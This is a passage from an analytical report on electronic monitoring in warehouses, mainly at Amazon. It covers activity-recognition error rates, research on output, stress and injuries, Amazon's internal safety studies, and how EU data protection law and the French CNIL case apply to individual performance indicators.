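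Accounts of the consequences differ. A former supervisor in California told the Bureau that there were 30 or 40 rules for stowing, that the cameras generated many of the violation reports, and that enough errors could lead to a write-up. Amazon replied that it uses the cameras only to track stock and does not use their data to coach workers on those rules, but confirmed that managers see stowing metrics. A spreadsheet obtained by the Senate HELP Committee calculates each worker's units per hour and includes a tab called "PPRNikeStow". The name suggests that output at the camera stations feeds into individual scores. If so, a recognition error could lower a worker's rate. Still, recognising where a product ends up is a narrower task than labelling everything a worker does.

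Other evidence shows only what is technically possible or what a company wants to sell. Stallman and Gallaudet's patent, *Computer vision and machine learning techniques for item tracking*, describes a way to estimate from video whether someone has placed an item successfully, but companies patent many things they never use. A brochure from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promotes an "Intent Detection System" trained on millions of videos of stowing and meant to reduce the scanning of bins. Rabot, a supplier of cameras for packing stations, advertises a customer that handles 25,000 orders a day at 19 stations, which doesn't show how accurate the system is.

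Amazon is also testing software that moves workers between jobs rather than scoring them. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises Business Insider reporting, describes a pilot that reviews staffing about every three minutes. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that managers have often overridden such software, complaining that it lacks context from the warehouse floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns. Workers who have to explain a gap in their scans make similar complaints. Amazon plans to enforce more of the software's recommendations automatically.

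### What a 3% error costs a picker

Suppose the invented warehouse starts to measure idle time with activity labels, and the software wrongly labels 3% of working time as idle. Over a 450-minute shift, the system wrongly records 450 × 0.03 = 13.5 idle minutes for each picker. For 100 pickers, this comes to 22.5 hours per shift, equal to three pickers' full shifts.

The average can hide large differences between pickers. If the error is 1% for one picker and 6% for another, 4.5 and 27 minutes of their work are wrongly counted as stops. Under a rule that triggers a warning at 30 minutes a day, the first picker has 25.5 minutes left for real stops, while the second has three and could exceed the limit with one trip to the toilet.

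Averaging over several weeks would help a picker who had one unlucky day, but not the picker with the 6% error, because her 27 minutes of error recur every shift.

The timing of errors also matters. If the 13.5 minutes are scattered across the shift a second at a time, a daily total includes them all, but a rule that counts only unbroken idle periods of ten minutes or more includes none. (One of the three scanner indicators in the French Amazon case also used a ten-minute threshold.) If all 13.5 minutes fall together because the software does not recognise the movements involved in clearing an aisle, the daily total is the same, but the picker also breaks the ten-minute rule. The picker with the 1% error could never reach ten minutes through errors alone, while the one with the 6% error could do so twice in a shift.

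Errors can also make a real pause look longer. If a picker stops for eight minutes and the software mislabels the minute before and the minute after as idle, the system records ten idle minutes and she reaches the threshold. Smoothing may also lengthen the recorded pause by deleting a brief "handling" label between two idle ones.

Employers can deal with scattered errors by ignoring very short idle periods. Bunched errors are harder to fix because someone has to find out which activity the software misreads. An on-site test would therefore be more useful if it also reported, for each person, the share of working time wrongly labelled idle and the longest unbroken stretch of such labels.

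### Work the figures leave out

Even a perfect record of movements would not show the reasons for them. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that her time off task increases when managers come over to talk, pallets need fixing or conveyor belts break down. Clark's announcement described much the same interruptions as legitimate reasons for logging off. Whether they count against her in practice depends on what the manager enters.

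Blocked locations cause a similar problem. A picker who finds a forklift in front of the shelf has to wait or come back later, and the item appears in the data as very slow. If she waits 12 minutes, she falls 20 items behind her quota.

A flat rate also ignores how many items a worker handles and how much they weigh. A former packer near St. Louis had a card that allowed 37 seconds per box, whether the box held one item or 30. Garg and colleagues found that even standards that vary the time allowed for each order can fail to reflect physical effort.

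Disability and injury appear in the data only as slowness. The same packer returned to full duty after an injury during the busiest season. She was in pain and far below the expected rate, and managers spoke to her about it several times. A worker with a medical condition can ask for an exemption, but must then disclose the condition to a supervisor. One worker who often needed the toilet told the committee's staff that explaining this had been embarrassing and demoralising.

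Motion recognition would change which of these people lose out. A wrist sensor records the same motion whether a picker walks to the toilet or to a shelf, so the software might count both as work. It might also class a picker who stands still to read a label as idle.

### Whether a count is fairer than a supervisor's impression

Employers have a reasonable argument for measurement. A supervisor of 100 pickers sees little of what each one does and may favour friends, or people who look busy. A count applies the same rule to everyone, and workers can check it. Amazon says that its expectations reflect what the team at a site achieves, and that fulfilment centre employees can look up their own performance at any time.

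A count can also work in an employee's favour by showing an improvement that a supervisor with a fixed opinion might not notice. In December 2018, Amazon wrote up Gerald Bryson, who checked stock on Staten Island, for counting 295 items an hour, 62% of the 478 it expected. The following month he counted nearly 8,000 items in four days and received written praise, as Reuters found in the company's files.

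But the comparison is fair only if people do similar work under similar conditions. If crowding slowed work in the invented warehouse by 16%, as it did in the Californian one, a picker who needed 36 seconds per item in a sparse aisle would need 41.8 in a crowded one, and her rate would fall from 100 items an hour to 86. That difference is more than twice the shortfall for which Amazon warned the New Jersey worker in 2017. Comparing people within the same building, as Amazon does, would not remove this difference.

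Ranking is also a problem because somebody is always slowest. A 5% rule would flag five of the 100 pickers every week, even if all of them met the quota. If the differences in their rates were pure chance, about 93% of the pickers would be in the bottom five at least once a year. Actual differences are not purely random, but a single week in the bottom five is still weak evidence against a picker. A second condition like the one in Amazon's 2020 policy, that the worker's rate be half the expected rate or less, would prevent most of these false alarms. Lilia García-Brower, California's labour commissioner, objected to the peer comparison at two Amazon warehouses for a different reason. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, quotes her warning that quotas workers do not know about increase the pressure to work faster.

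Supervisors also have considerable discretion over how measurements are used. In the toilet case, a manager excused 14 of the 48 minutes. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that managers could code slow periods so that they did not lower anyone's rate, and one low-level manager reported that dismissals depended partly on whether the warehouse was short of staff. When Amazon paused discipline for speed and quality early in the pandemic, an internal team found that managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety.

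The supervisor's impression therefore still affects which gaps are excused, but it now comes with a number that looks precise. The count is an improvement if the employer adjusts it for the aisle and the items, and if workers can explain a gap while they still remember it. In at least two cases in Amazon's records, more than ten days passed before a manager told the worker about the consequences. One worker told the committee's staff that she carries a notebook to record how she spends her time, in case anyone asks.

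## Weighing the effects on output, injuries and stress

On average, electronic monitoring does little to raise workers' output and slightly increases their stress. Its effect on injuries is less certain. Some sensors can detect hazards, and several internal Amazon analyses link fast work to injuries, but none of this evidence separates the effects of monitoring from those of the quotas that employers use it to enforce.

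### The GAO review

The broadest overview comes from GAO. For its 2025 review, its staff found 249 studies published between 2020 and 2024, set aside 67 as irrelevant and 60 as too weak, and kept 122. They also interviewed 11 organisations: six research bodies, three advocacy groups and two trade associations from the security industry. The main counts are as follows:

- Of 36 studies on physical health and safety, 13 found that the tools can alert workers to problems, 13 found a lower risk of injury, four found a higher risk and three found greater fatigue.
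- Of 38 studies on mental health, two found that workers feel safer when employers monitor for safety. Eight found harm from constant surveillance, and six found harm from secrecy about it.
- Of 26 studies on employment opportunities, five found negative effects for women and two for older workers.

Some studies are counted more than once, so it would be a mistake to weigh the findings by these counts alone. Seven studies appear in both groups of 13, so the favourable evidence on physical health comes from 19 studies, not 26. Two of the four studies that found a higher injury risk also appear among those that found a lower one. The other two cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers and New York's delivery gig workers.

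GAO concludes that the effect depends on what employers use the tools for. Eight of the 11 organisations said monitoring for safety can reduce injuries, and seven said monitoring productivity can push people to hurry and get hurt. The review gives no average effect sizes. GAO warns that many of the studies rely on workers' self-reports, that few use clinical measures, and that studies which do not follow people over time cannot show long-term effects.

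### Does monitoring raise output?

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pools results from 70 samples in 63 studies to estimate the size of the effect. It expresses each result as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 in which 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | Field studies only |
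|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.16 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.13 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Not calculated |

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring did not improve performance, although they had expected it to. Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly or wasting the employer's resources, was slightly more common among monitored workers. This could be because workers resented being monitored, or because employers chose to monitor workplaces that already had problems.

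*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) reached much the same conclusion from 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found higher stress whatever form the monitoring took. The two analyses probably share many of the same studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

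Neither result applies straightforwardly to warehouse work. The participants in Siegel and colleagues' samples were 29 years old on average, half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and the field research took place largely in call centres. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and people whose jobs depend on their measured output may well behave differently.

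The field studies are also consistent with a gain large enough to matter to a warehouse manager. Their interval for the correlation between monitoring and performance runs from −0.03 to 0.11. Suppose pickers in the invented warehouse average 100 items an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) of 15. If half of them were monitored, a correlation of 0.04 would mean that those pickers picked about 1.2 more items an hour than the rest. Across the interval, the difference would range from 0.9 fewer to 3.3 more. Even the top of that range, 3.3%, is below the 5% that Batt and Gallino's simulations attributed to better planning.

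More frequent assessment may improve performance where monitoring already exists. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) followed call-centre employees over time and found that call quality was better when less time passed between assessments. A second study, in two call centres, linked supervisors' use of the monitoring data to better performance. Everyone in these studies was monitored, so neither study shows what would happen without monitoring. Bhave also cautioned that very heavy use of monitoring could damage performance by undermining fairness and autonomy (quoted in Association for Psychological Science, *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?*).

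Warehouse evidence is somewhat more favourable to employers. Lu (2026), in *The algorithmic management paradox*, reviewed 41 sources and concluded that using software to pace and monitor work may improve reliability and throughput in the short term. Lu coded the sources alone, calculated no average effect, and presented the conclusions as propositions for others to test.

One reason the average could be close to zero is that people shift their effort towards whatever the system measures. Inside State Government's *Employee performance monitoring proves a pitfall for HR, study finds* reports on Australian research into this problem. Tyler Okimoto, a co-author of the research, said that employees are less likely to neglect unmeasured work when they trust their organisation to be fair and consistent. If warehouse workers neglect tasks such as picking up loose packaging or showing a new colleague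 where things are, a higher pick rate would overstate the gain.

An employer could fairly object that no warehouse can run without scans, so a comparison with "no monitoring" is irrelevant. The useful comparison is between using scans to score individual workers and using the same scans only for stock and planning, but the meta-analyses do not make this comparison.

### Amazon's injury figures

People disagree about injuries at Amazon partly because they use different comparisons. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023. It also found that, in each of the past seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in other companies' warehouses. Both can be true because Amazon is so large that its own injuries raise the industry average.

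Amazon replied that its large warehouses should be compared with employers of more than 1,000 people, since these warehouses have 1,400 employees on average. It reported 6.3 recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) in its delivery operations, against an industry average of 9.7. It also said that its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023, and that injuries causing at least a day of missed work fell by 75%.

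*Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, analyses the injury data that Amazon submitted to the federal safety regulator. Amazon had promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, but in 2024 the rate was still more than 80% above that goal. About 38% of its US workers were at sites where the rate had risen since 2023. According to the Center's *'Get back to work'*, Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024 but accounted for 56% of the serious injuries. These shares imply that Amazon had about twice as many serious injuries per worker as other US warehouse employers.

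Lost-time injuries can also fall even when just as many workers are hurt, because an employer who moves an injured picker to lighter work instead of sending her home records no lost day. The Nation (2024) cites an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, that put Amazon's rate of such "light duty" cases at 5.1 per 100 employees, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon answered that the categories are subjective and that competitors use different reporting codes.

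US employers reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). A company whose injury rate falls should therefore show that it fell by more than the national rate before crediting its own safety programme.

### What Amazon's own analysts found

Amazon staff's comparisons of workers within the company are more useful than the industry comparisons. In 2020 a team called Project Soteria tried to find out why injuries early in the pandemic had dropped 40% below the previous year's level. It examined 42 possible factors across about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

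Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March 2020 and paused discipline for slow work two weeks later, which created something close to an experiment. Soteria concluded that the pause in discipline had contributed to the fall in injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for speed. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a reported injury 15% less likely.

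Soteria's analysts asked Amazon to keep the pause in discipline while they continued their research. According to documents obtained by the Senate HELP Committee, senior managers refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries that would not hurt productivity or delivery times. When Amazon resumed discipline in October 2020, it narrowed automatic warnings from the slowest 5% of workers to the slowest 3%, but it later went back to 5%.

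In 2022 another Amazon team, Core AI, reviewed the work and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its data, people who averaged 250 items an hour had almost half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers have a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury" and also work more slowly.

People in pain slow down, and that alone could explain both teams' results. A picker with a sore shoulder might be warned for working too slowly and report the injury a week later, so warnings would seem to raise the risk of injury. In Core AI's data, the same case would make slow work seem to raise that risk. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and had no data on the rates Amazon expected of them. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a manager tells an individual worker to speed up.

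A third team, Project Elderwand, studied lower-back strain among pickers who stand at a station while robots bring the shelves. It proposed a limit of 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks, compared with an average of 2,398 per shift. It estimated that every additional 100 picks raised the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, and that the limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%.

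Those two estimates are hard to reconcile. Cutting picks from 2,398 to 1,940 removes 458, which at 0.7% to 0.9% per hundred would reduce the risk by only 3% to 4%. The larger estimate matches the 19.1% cut in picks, so it appears to assume that risk falls in direct proportion to repetitions. The limit may still be sensible, but its benefit is much too uncertain to state to one decimal place. It would also be wrong to apply the limit to the invented warehouse, where pickers handle 750 items a shift but walk between them.

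Amazon says its trial of forced breaks showed they were ineffective. However, the team designed the trial to look for disruption to operations and included too few people to measure injuries. An Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit. This is a reason to reject the software, but the trial did not test the limit itself.

The most encouraging result came from a 2021 trial of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state. Muscle and joint disorders fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of the shift on a different job. Their pick rate dropped from 300 an hour to 260, then rose above 300. The trial covered only one site over three months, and workers may have become faster through practice rather than rotation.

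Amazon calls Soteria's analysis flawed and points to a Washington judge who heard six weeks of evidence, cancelled the state regulator's citations, and ruled that the regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal, but Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards* reported that the regulator was still appealing. The ruling is a strong reason not to treat the link between pace and injuries as settled, but it does not prove that the pace is safe.

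Amazon also argues that speed cannot be the cause of injuries, because its injury rate fell while its deliveries became faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting out steps. A parcel can arrive a day sooner without anyone picking more items an hour, so this trend does not show whether picking faster injures people.

### Why a link between quotas and injuries does not isolate monitoring

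Proof that higher quotas cause more injuries would not show that scanners or wrist sensors do. Employers set quotas with stopwatches long before they had either device, and a warehouse can scan every item without setting targets for workers. Monitoring probably contributes to injuries by letting employers enforce quotas minute by minute, so that workers cannot slow down unnoticed, but comparing fast and slow warehouses cannot confirm this.

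Closely monitored warehouses differ from others in more than their monitoring. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study that found 77% more non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses, but fewer severe ones. Robots remove much of the walking, bring the next shelf immediately and can raise the expected rate. A researcher who compared closely monitored sites with others might therefore largely be measuring the effects of robots.

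The pause in 2020 is better evidence because monitoring changed within the same buildings, but other conditions changed too. Amazon gave workers unlimited unpaid time off until May, the pandemic altered demand and staffing, and people may have avoided first-aid rooms.

A convincing test would keep the quota, the layout and the shifts the same and vary only whether managers could see individual records. It would have to be large. Suppose 100 pickers have six recordable injuries a year. If hiding the records prevented one injury in five, the expected number would drop to 4.8, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, researchers would need nearly 6,000 picker-years in each of two groups. A year's injury figures from a single site are therefore unlikely to show a works council whether hiding the records prevents injuries. Reports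 of pain, which are more common than recordable injuries, would give an earlier indication.

### Stress, autonomy and turnover

The evidence on stress is more consistent, though the effects are small. In Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in the laboratory, which suggests that short experiments don't capture the stress of being monitored every day.

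Their results on feedback count against the idea that showing workers their own figures will solve the problem. Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 when the system gave feedback, compared with −0.02 when it did not. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. Targets made little clear difference to stress, although satisfaction was lower where they existed. These comparisons rest on small groups of studies that differ in other respects, and feedback from a supervisor who wants to help is not the same as a figure that workers face all day. Interviews with warehouse workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describe the productivity rate as a constant reminder of the expected pace.

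*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger and more recent sample of 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland, who were interviewed by telephone in spring 2022. Of these workers, 28% said their employer used digital devices to monitor them. Monitored workers had 9% to 14% higher odds of reporting each of five problems: fatigue, stress or depression, muscle and joint pain, headaches or eyestrain, and accidents.

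The difference is modest. If 38 of 100 unmonitored workers reported fatigue, 12% higher odds would mean that about 41 of 100 monitored workers did. Familiar pressures, such as lack of time and bullying, were much more strongly associated with every problem. The result for accidents is also uncertain. When Müller and colleagues allowed the association between accidents and all three kinds of algorithmic management to differ by country, it was statistically significant only in Greece and Sweden.

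The survey questioned each person once, so it cannot show whether monitoring came before the health problem. Nearly 62% of respondents had a university-level education, which is not typical of warehouse pickers. On the other hand, the analysis adjusted for time pressure and lack of autonomy. If monitoring harms people by increasing time pressure and reducing autonomy, that adjustment removes part of its effect from the estimate.

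*The power of precision*, by Deng, Lu and colleagues, found that algorithmic monitoring can improve well-being by making the organisation seem fairer. The study collected data in several waves from people in conventional jobs. The effect is plausible for people who have worked under a supervisor with favourites, but it depends on workers perceiving the organisation as fairer, which is unlikely if the system records delays from a blocked aisle as idle time.

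The results are mixed partly because autonomy can mean several things. Lu distinguishes control over when to work, how to do a task, and how to handle exceptions. Pickers in the Californian clothing warehouse kept control over their method because they chose their own route, even though the company timed every pick. A system that also dictated the route would remove that control, possibly without any new sensors. A works council should therefore ask what workers may still decide, as well as what the system records.

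The evidence on staff turnover is thin. Lu notes concern about turnover in studies of warehouses and logistics but gives no effect size. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) draws on Reddit posts in which workers described stress and lower productivity under surveillance, and some resisted by quitting. People who post about surveillance probably dislike it more than most workers do. Surveys of current employees may understate this dislike, because those who found surveillance unbearable may already have left. An employer could learn more by comparing resignation rates before and after installing a new system with those at similar sites that did not install it.

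### Sensors that warn of strain or collisions

A posture sensor on the back or belt measures how far the wearer bends and twists, and vibrates when the movement exceeds a set limit. A collision warning typically uses radio tags on people and forklifts, and sounds an alarm when they come too close to each other. Both could prevent injuries that a quota system would not detect.

Most of the evidence shows only that such devices can detect a danger. The 13 studies GAO lists under reduced injury risk include an antenna design, a pilot study of ballet dancers and a feasibility test of wristbands for construction workers. None of the titles mentions warehouses. Before paying for such a system, an employer should ask for a comparison of injuries or pain among people with and without the warnings.

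Warnings can also be wrong. If a posture sensor wrongly flagged 4% of the 750 picks in a picker's shift, she would get 30 false warnings, one every 15 minutes, and would probably start ignoring them. An inertial sensor also cannot measure how much a box weighs. Even a correct warning is useless if heavy goods are stored at floor level, because she has to bend to pick them up.

Amazon's experience gives some reason for caution about prompts in general. Its workstations offer a 30-second pause each hour for stretching or breathing exercises, but according to an internal document obtained by the Senate HELP Committee, these prompts had not reduced recordable muscle and joint disorders. Changing where goods are stored looks more promising. Amazon says that software directing people to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height reduced cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average, and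 on the shoulder by 7%. These figures measure strain, not injuries, but the method requires data only on where the goods are, not on who is bending.

Most of these benefits do not require managers to see records of named workers. A device can vibrate to alert its wearer immediately and then delete the reading. A forklift alarm has to detect that a person is nearby but does not have to identify them. A safety team can find a badly designed shelf from the number of deep bends at each location. Elderwand's proposed breaks would have needed a running count at the workstation, but nobody would have had to pass it on to a supervisor.

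There are exceptions where data on named workers is useful. A physiotherapist may need one person's movements to plan a return to work, and rescuers may need to know who is missing after a fire. An injured worker might also want her own record as evidence of how often she had to lift. In each case, someone other than the line manager can hold the data. If managers can see posture warnings by name, they may treat a worker who picks from low shelves as careless, which gives her a reason not to wear the sensor.

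### Arguments that the numbers do not settle

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has made a general case for data-rich workplaces. The best argument for them is that employers cannot fix problems they do not measure. Without records, a dangerous aisle goes unnoticed, a supervisor's favourites get the easy work, and managers mistake a slow process for a slow worker. Restricting data collection because some employers misuse it would also deprive workers of these benefits.

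That argument is persuasive for data about shelves, routes and near-collisions. It is weaker for individual scores, since the research above finds that monitoring people raises output only slightly on average, at best. It also depends on employers acting on what they learn. Amazon had unusually rich data on injuries, but its managers rejected the main changes its first team of analysts proposed.

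Some objections concern dignity and would stand even if monitoring caused no stress. On this view, requiring a person to account for minutes in the toilet treats them as a machine with unexplained downtime. Defenders of monitoring can answer that work has always involved supervision, and that an accurate count is more respectful than a supervisor's hunch. That answer works well for scans, which record the handling of an item, but less well for continuous labels of what a worker's body is doing, because these also cover moments that are none of the employer's business.

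People doing heavy work often slow down when something hurts and catch up later. When Amazon stopped monitoring rates in 2020, idle time rose, and Soteria's analysts suggested that workers were breaking up long periods of fast work. An employer can reply that parcels have deadlines and that when one person slows down, a colleague has to speed up. This justifies a target for the shift or the team, but not penalties for a single ten-minute gap if the picker still finishes her 750 items.

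The same quota can burden some workers more than others. Suppose a pregnant picker in the invented warehouse needs six extra five-minute breaks. She has 420 minutes left to pick 750 items, so she must pick 107 an hour while her colleagues pick 100. GAO's interviewees also warned that employers may base benchmarks on groups with too few older, female or disabled workers, and that older people may skip breaks they need for their health.

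*‘Delay, Deny, Discipline’ Is Amazon’s Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (Labor Notes, 2026) describes a lawsuit involving Willamina Barclay, a pregnant picker at an Amazon warehouse in Rochester, New York. According to the lawsuit, Barclay felt lightheaded and asked for a seat, but the manager refused because she had no formal accommodation, although she had requested one many times. In this account, the decision came from a manager rather than a scanner.

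The best argument for measurement here is that data can expose such burdens. Records could show that older pickers fall behind only in the aisles with heavy goods, and the employer could then adjust the quota or move the goods. One researcher told GAO that systems which locate workers and bring objects to them may reduce injuries among older and disabled people. But records help only if somebody looks for unequal effects and changes the standard.

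**Who receives the gains.** If monitoring raised output by 3%, the 100 pickers would handle 2,250 more items a shift, the output of three additional pickers. The employer could hire fewer people, lower its prices or keep the profit. Or it could give each picker about 13 minutes of extra paid rest and keep total output the same as before. Workers told the Senate committee's staff that meeting Amazon's quotas brought them no reward.

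Employers can point out that they pay for the system and bear the risk that it fails, and that competition may lead them to pass savings on to customers, or the savings may keep a warehouse open. These are reasons for the company to receive a share of the gain, but not for the workers whose movements produced the data to receive none, particularly if they also bear the added strain. A works council can therefore ask to see the gain projected in the business case and bargain over it as it would over any other change in productivity.

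## Testing whether each measurement is lawful under European data protection law

European data protection law allows employers to time their pickers, but they must justify each measurement separately. In the two main Amazon cases, one French and one German, the courts tolerated closer measurement than the regulators did. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted three scanner indicators that the French regulator, CNIL, had condemned, but it agreed with CNIL that Amazon had no good reason to keep all its workers' figures for 31 days. Neither case concerned worn motion sensors or video recognition, so applying the rulings to those tools requires inference.

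### Five questions for each indicator

An assessor should start with a list of indicators, because the legal test applies to each one rather than to the system as a whole. The same scan may update the stock record, alert a supervisor and count towards a warning, and the employer has to justify each use.

The employer first states the purpose of the measurement. Article 5 of the GDPR requires a specific purpose, and "efficiency" is too vague to test. "Send help when a picker's scanner has been silent for ten minutes" is much better, because an assessor can ask who sends the help, how soon it arrives and what that person needs to see. The stated purpose also restricts later uses. An employer that buys wrist sensors to find shelves that strain people's backs cannot start scoring pickers with the same readings unless it shows that the new use is compatible with the original purpose, taking into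 account the consequences for the pickers.

The employer then needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, few of which suit individual performance data. Consent is rarely valid, because a picker cannot easily refuse her employer. A legal obligation can justify recording hours, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that member states must make employers measure daily working time, but that duty does not extend to counting items. The employment contract justifies only measurements without which the employer could not carry it out, such as those needed to calculate an agreed bonus. For most measures of speed and inactivity, that leaves legitimate interest. A picker can object for reasons specific to her, such as a medical condition, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

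An employer can rely on legitimate interest only if the indicator is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose about as well. One way to check is to ask what the supervisor could no longer do without the indicator. If the live order data already show that aisle 3 is falling behind, a timer on each person there may add little. The measurement must also achieve its purpose. An employer that defends individual scores because they raise output has a weak argument, since Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had almost no average effect on performance.

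Even a necessary indicator can burden workers too much. An assessor should consider how constant the measurement is, whether workers could reasonably expect it, what happens to a worker with a bad figure, and how easily the worker can correct an error in it. According to Wolters Kluwer, CNIL also drew in the French case on a 2014 opinion by European data protection authorities that counts fear and anxiety among the effects to consider. It combined this with an article of the French Labour Code that lets employers restrict workers' rights only where the task justifies it and in proportion to the aim.

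If the indicator passes, the employer still has to limit how detailed it is and how long it is stored. A figure that a supervisor may lawfully see today can become unlawful to keep next month. The employer bears the burden of proof throughout, so it cannot justify keeping data merely because it might need it one day.

### What the human rights court in Strasbourg adds

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, decides whether states have protected the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It does not fine employers, but its criteria guide national courts when they decide, for example, whether to uphold a dismissal based on monitoring.

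The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company recorded an engineer's messages on a work chat account for about a week, including private ones to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of the internet. The court held, by 11 votes to six, that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected his privacy. It set out the questions that national courts should ask:

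- Did the employer tell the worker clearly and in advance that it might monitor, and how?
- How far did the monitoring go, how long did it last, and how many people saw the results?
- What legitimate reason did the employer have?
- Would a less intrusive method have been enough?
- What were the consequences for the worker, and did the employer use the results for the stated aim?
- What safeguards did the worker have?

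Most of these questions overlap with the GDPR test, and the court has since applied them to tools closer to those in a warehouse. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket with unexplained stock losses filmed its tills with hidden cameras, without telling staff, and dismissed those it caught stealing. The court found no violation, giving weight to the serious suspicion of theft, the ten days of filming and the small number of people who saw the recordings. It also held that workers can expect a great deal of privacy in toilets and changing rooms, but less in places that colleagues or the public can see.

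*Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022) concerned a medical sales representative whose company car had a GPS tracker that also ran outside working hours. The court found no violation by four votes to three, partly because the Portuguese appeal court had relied only on the distances driven, which the company used to check travel expenses.

Both rulings help employers somewhat, since a warehouse aisle is not a private place and workers usually know about their scanners. But the Spanish supermarket filmed for ten days because it suspected theft. An employer that permanently tracks 100 pickers without suspecting any of them would need a different justification. The Portuguese case also suggests that employers are safer if they use only the data needed to answer their question.

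### When the employer needs an impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written analysis of risks, called an impact assessment, before any high-risk use of personal data. Guidelines issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2017 list nine warning signs and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. A scanner system that scores named workers shows three of them: it evaluates people, it monitors them systematically, and it covers employees, who count as vulnerable because they depend on their employer. Activity recognition adds a fourth, the use of new technology, and often a fifth, the combination of several datasets. CNIL's list of cases that require an assessment includes the constant monitoring of employees' activity. A warehouse that introduces activity recognition for named workers should therefore assume that it needs an assessment.

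The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, analyse whether it is necessary and proportionate, analyse the risks to workers, and set out the measures that will reduce them. If the employer has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of workers or their representatives. If the remaining risk is high, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when managers who used to receive weekly totals start to receive live alerts.

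The description of risks is the part most likely to lack detail. An assessor can't judge a risk from "some inaccuracy is possible". For the invented warehouse, a useful assessment would include the 13.5 false idle minutes that mislabelling adds to the average picker's shift and the 27 it adds for some pickers. It would also include the rule that a picker with 27 false minutes might break as a result, and who can correct her record. The supplier can provide the accuracy figures, but the employer, as controller, remains responsible for the assessment.

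The French case gives little guidance on impact assessments. CNIL found that Amazon had breached Articles 5, 6, 12, 13 and 32 of the GDPR, but it did not list a missing impact assessment among the breaches.

### The French Amazon case: what CNIL decided

CNIL investigated Amazon's warehouses after press reports about them, and also received complaints from employees. In November 2019 its inspectors visited the company's offices and two warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, which together had 2,714 employees and over 3,000 temporary workers. According to Wolters Kluwer, the scanners fed 43 quality indicators. A supervisor could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the past hour and any interruptions. Idle time appeared as a blue bar on a dashboard. Supervisors could view the raw data or hourly, daily and weekly statistics for 31 days. If a worker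 accumulated too much idle time or her weekly performance fell by more than 10%, Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining, and disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed.

CNIL accepted that the demands of Amazon's business could justify a scanner system. It objected to three indicators, which it said had no valid legal ground, and to the amount of data Amazon kept.

The "stow machine gun" indicator flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one while stowing. Amazon defended it as a check that people take enough time to inspect items and adopt a safe posture. "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more. Amazon told CNIL that this usually meant a technical fault, a worker who needed help or an unauthorised break. "Latency" covered shorter interruptions, which Amazon defended tracking by arguing that supervisors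 could not check in person whether thousands of people were at their stations.

CNIL decided that all three went too far. It reasoned that workers can expect some supervision, but not that their employer will track their actions to the nearest second. Measuring interruptions could force workers to justify any pause, and supervisors already had many other real-time figures for managing quality and safety.

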